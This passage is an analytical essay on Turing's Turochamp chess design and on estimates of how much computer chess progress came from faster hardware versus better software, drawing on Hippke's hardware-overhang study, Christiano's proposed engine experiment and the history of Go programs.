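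None of these writers uses Turochamp to argue that other AI ideas are only waiting for better hardware, and explicit arguments for this seem rare. Anyone making one would have to separate three claims: that people could write down the rules before a machine ran them, that faster hardware made the rules practical, and that it made them powerful.

### From written rules to a practical program

Turing's game against Glennie shows that the written rules were complete enough to use. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) states that the algorithm could not play a full game, but in this one the algorithm played 29 moves and resigned. The rules still fell somewhat short of a program, because later programmers had to decide how deep to search and when to stop.

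Faster hardware also made the rules practical. Turing's figures imply at least 15.5 minutes a move on the machine he imagined, while the ChessBase engine needs less than five milliseconds. But a computer good enough for the job may well have existed by 1957. In that year Bernstein's program looked four plies ahead on an IBM 704 in about eight minutes. It followed seven plausible moves at each ply, which, as PyTuroChamp's documentation works out, gives at most this many positions:

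7 + 7<sup>2</sup> + 7<sup>3</sup> + 7<sup>4</sup> = 2,800

If Bernstein's program examined 2,800 positions in its eight minutes on the IBM 704, it handled about six a second. At that rate, the 900 positions that lie two plies ahead in a typical middlegame would take about two and a half minutes, within Turing's target of two or three minutes a move. This estimate is optimistic, because it leaves out following up captures and because Bernstein's program may have examined fewer positions. Still, the IBM 704 could probably have played by Turing's rules at a bearable speed.

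Nobody seems to have programmed Turing's rules until the early 2000s. For more than four decades, then, Turochamp probably lacked a programmer rather than a machine that could run it. By 1957 programmers had their own chess programs to improve and little practical reason to go back to Turing's.

### What speed adds to playing strength

A faster computer strengthens Turing's program only if the extra speed is used to search deeper or to run better rules. With the same rules and search depth, the program chooses the same moves in less time. The engine that lost to Kasparov in 16 moves would have lost the same game on a computer a thousand times as fast.

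Depth is expensive. According to Thompson and colleagues, the computing power behind chess programs grew about a hundred-million-fold (10<sup>8</sup>) between 1957 and 2019. If each extra ply multiplies the work by 30, that growth pays for this many more plies:

log 10<sup>8</sup> ÷ log 30 = 5.4

With alpha-beta pruning, if a program examines the best moves first, each extra ply multiplies the work by only about 5.5 (the square root of 30), so the same growth in computing power allows 10.8 extra plies. A software technique missing from Turing's essay could therefore double the depth gained from faster hardware.

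Deeper search would fix some of the program's faults, including its blindness to simple forks, but it would do less for its positional play. Because position-play values involve no looking ahead, a ten-ply search would choose between materially equal moves by the same scores as a two-ply search. PyTuroChamp's author reports that under the unmodified rules, the program tends to move its queen all over the board in the opening and seldom advances its pawns. These habits would persist on a faster machine wherever the search found no difference in material.

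The best test would rate Turing's rules at several depths, but nobody seems to have published such ratings. The programmer herohde runs a Lichess bot that searches one full ply, alongside the two-ply version, and comparing them would at least show how much the second ply adds. The comparison could not show much about the rules' potential, since herohde explains in notes on the software site pkg.go.dev (2023) that these engines search to low depths "to entertain rather than win".

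The nearest evidence comes from Ken Thompson's chess computer, Belle. In the late 1970s, Thompson had Belle play 20-game matches against itself, with one side searching a ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5½ against the five-ply version. The benefit of an extra ply shrank as the program became stronger. Turing's rules would very probably gain from extra plies too, but Belle evaluated positions differently, so its results cannot show how much.

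### An idea that hardware has not made practical

Turing's essay also contains an idea that no computer can yet carry out. His rule for a machine with infinite speed and unlimited storage would find a perfect move by working backwards from the end of every possible game. The number of games is finite if a game must end in a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. The machine marks a position with White to move as a win if some move leads to a position already marked as a win. Failing that, it marks the position as a draw if some move leads to a draw, and otherwise as a loss. When Black is to move, it swaps wins and losses.

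Turing considered this rule of "merely academic interest" for chess. He added that even where a machine could apply it, the rule would not suit play against a weak opponent, whose mistakes a good player ought to exploit. In a drawn position, any move that keeps the draw satisfies the rule.

Faster computers have barely helped with the problem. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Even if it had played through 200 million complete games a second, it would have needed about 10<sup>104</sup> years to get through Shannon's 10<sup>120</sup> possible games. To finish in one year, it would have needed roughly thirteen further speed-ups, each as large as the hundred-million-fold gain between 1957 and 2019. Many games pass through the same positions, so a sensible program would avoid most of this work, but far too much would remain.

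The rule has become useful on smaller problems. Plaat puts the number of positions in draughts at 10<sup>18</sup> and describes how the Canadian computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his team proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. In chess, Deep Blue had a database of endings with only five or six pieces left, where so little of the game remains that working backwards from the end is feasible.

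Both of Turing's ideas were precise and needed better hardware than he had. A limited search plays a little better with each extra ply, whereas the infinite-speed rule gives no answer until the machine has followed enough lines to their end. Turing could see this difference in the early 1950s by estimating the work each required. Anyone who cites Turochamp to defend some other idea would have to make the same kind of estimate.

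### Measuring the shares of hardware and software

Researchers usually measure chess strength in Elo ratings, which convert the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score. If a player leads by *d* points, and a draw counts as half a win, the formula is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

A 100-point rating lead gives a player a 64% chance of winning, according to CNRS News. Ratings depend only on results, so a player can gain points by playing poorly against someone who plays worse.

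Copeland credits hardware much more than advances in AI for the improvement in computer chess since Turing's day. Faster processors and larger memories let each generation of machines examine more moves. This is Copeland's judgement, and he does not measure how much each contributed. He also thinks Deep Blue taught researchers little or nothing about human thought, which Turing had hoped chess programming would help explain.

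Thompson and colleagues compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power each program used. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, enough for the stronger program to score about 80% against the weaker one. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings, which left 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. Across the five fields they studied, which also included weather forecasting and oil exploration, the share explained by computing power ranged from 49% to 94%.

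The 88% is a correlation, however, and comparing ratings with computing power over time cannot separate the effects of hardware and software, because programs with faster hardware were usually also newer programs with better software. In 2008, for example, the top rating on a Swedish list of chess programs jumped by about four years' worth of normal progress. AI Impacts attributes the jump to the list's testers moving some programs to faster computers just as a stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Other lists kept the same hardware and also recorded a large rise. The Swedish list's jump was larger by roughly 120 points, about what the average program on that list gained, so the faster computers probably explain the difference.

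Running one program on slower and slower hardware avoids the problem. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, did this with Stockfish 8, a leading chess engine. In a hardware overhang, computers are already powerful enough to do a task well but nobody has found the software, which is the reverse of the situation usually ascribed to Turochamp. Hippke simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish, slower versions of itself and some older engines, limiting how many positions each could search. Hippke then used old benchmarks to match each limit to a processor speed and an approximate year.

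Stockfish still played at Kasparov's level, a rating of 2,850, when running at 68 million instructions a second. A 1994 desktop computer with a 486 processor could run 70 million. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov three years later, and ordinary programs took even longer. AI Impacts dates the first program with a higher rating than any human to 2006. Hippke puts the largest overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

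Hippke's results also suggest that the 242-point figure attributes to hardware some gains that came from software. Stockfish started at about 3,400 points on a machine capable of 100 billion instructions a second and lost 550 points when slowed to 68 million, or about 175 points for each factor of ten. Deep Blue's designers had assumed 200. Over the period that Thompson and colleagues studied, ratings rose by 37.6 points a year and computing power by about a seventh of a factor of ten. At 175 to 200 points per factor of ten, hardware alone would explain 24 to 28 of those 37.6 points, or roughly two-thirds to three-quarters. This is a rough estimate, since the value of extra speed depends on the program and on how strong it already is.

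Hippke found that the gap between old and new software narrows on 386 processors, the generation before the 486, and explained that no algorithm can do much with so little computing power. The Ferranti Mark I was far slower still, running 800 instructions a second, about 1/85,000 of the speed at which Stockfish matched Kasparov. Hippke did not test anything near that speed, but the trend suggests that better software would not have made the Mark I a strong player.

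### Software written for bigger computers

Stockfish's programmers wrote it for modern machines, which makes it harder to divide the credit between software and hardware. Christiano (2021), an AI researcher, distinguished software that is better on any machine from software that is better suited to large ones in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He wanted to know how quickly software might improve once AI systems worked on it, and offered up to $10,000 for an experiment with two matches. In one, a new engine plays an old engine on the old hardware, and the new engine gets less and less computing power until it can only just win. In the other, the old engine plays on new hardware and gets more and more power until it can beat the new one.

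In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine might win with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware to win. The new software would then be equivalent to 100 times more hardware on the old machine and 10,000 times more on the new one, and the difference would come from the new software's adaptation to bigger computers.

Hippke had already tested one side of the comparison by slowing down a modern engine, and Christiano proposed to pay $1,000 for that work. The other side required testing old engines on new hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that old programs play much better on modern computers. This confirms that hardware helps, but it doesn't show how much of the newer programs' lead comes from adaptation.

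In the discussion below Christiano's post, Hippke predicted that such experiments would show that algorithms accounted for about 70% of the progress over the previous 25 years and computing power for 30%. The arithmetic behind this forecast is doubtful. Hippke compared 700 points that Stockfish had gained from better software over eight years with 375 points from a 400-fold increase in computing power, at 70 points per doubling. But a 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings, or about 600 points, which would make the split nearly even. The figure of 375 fits a 40-fold increase.

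The forecast and the 88% that Thompson and colleagues found for hardware seem to conflict because the two figures measure different things. When programmers adapt an engine to faster computers, a comparison across the decades tends to count the gain as hardware, because it appears along with the new machines. A comparison of old and new engines on one modern computer counts it as software. Neither method can give a single correct share if part of the progress required both better hardware and better software.

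### Go, neural networks and training

In the board game Go, Turing's design fell short even on much faster machines. A typical position has about 250 possible moves, and programmers found no quick and reliable way to score who was ahead. Plaat recounts that programs built on minimax search and a hand-written evaluation, as in chess, stayed at the level of a middling amateur for years. Progress came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations instead of trying to examine them all. In 2016 AlphaGo, which combined this method with neural networks, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol four games to one.

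Neural networks are arguably a better example than Turochamp of an idea that became powerful once hardware was fast enough. Most games researchers had thought them too slow and inaccurate, and Plaat remembers students' theses that seemed to confirm it. In 2013 graphics processors made it possible to train a network to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Getting from there to AlphaGo still took two more years of work and a search method that had not existed a decade earlier.

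These networks also shift much of the computing from play to training. Someone replying to Christiano pointed out that the Go program KataGo reaches a rating of about 2,300 on a single processor core with almost no search, a level that older programs could not reach on large clusters. They credited new hardware for the improvement, arguing that the algorithms came from comparatively old research, and concluded that chess engines from the 1990s reveal little about modern AI. Christiano thought the rate of return on research in one kind of software was still some evidence about another kind.

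Training also complicates the idea of a hardware overhang. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, would reach about 3,000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, a desktop processor of the 1990s, though Stockfish needed only half the computing power to do the same. Nobody could have trained Leela's network on such a machine in a reasonable time. An old computer may therefore be fast enough to run a program that its owners could not have produced, so Christiano wanted the experiment to exclude, or at least measure, any knowledge that engines had gained from large computers.

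### Which early ideas people remember

The case is also subject to selection bias. Historians remember Turochamp because computers later mastered chess with a similar design. Early proposals that never worked attract less attention, so a list of famous precedents will make waiting for hardware look more likely to succeed than it was. A reply to Christiano raised a related objection to using chess as an example, which is that chess programs have improved steadily through many small tricks, whereas other problems have yielded to a single breakthrough or barely needed new software after the first programs.

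One partial remedy is to look at everything Turing proposed in the essay, including the rarely cited parts. Copeland lists several features that became standard: rules of thumb to guide the search, numerical evaluation, minimax, deeper search of promising lines and separate treatment of the endgame. Turing's suggestion that a machine might adjust its own piece values also held up. Arthur Samuel's draughts program, published in 1959, tuned its evaluation in a similar way, and Deep Blue's designers used master games to tune theirs. Two ideas fared worse: the infinite-speed rule and the practice of dividing one side's material by the other's, which PyTuroChamp's author replaced with the now common subtraction. This is a good record, but Turing was an exceptional researcher writing about a problem that suited computers unusually well. A fair test would need a list of proposals from the 1940s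 and 1950s, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

The successful parts of Turochamp were not Turing's alone. Copeland traces the foundations of minimax to a 1928 theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann, and Shannon arrived at search and evaluation independently. Chess programming would probably have developed in much the same way without Turochamp. The program is therefore evidence that people could foresee a workable design, but not that later success depended on someone writing it down early.

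Knowing how a chess program could work did not let anyone predict when one would beat the world champion. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. They had running programs and much better computers than Turing's, but Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov took almost four times as long as they expected.
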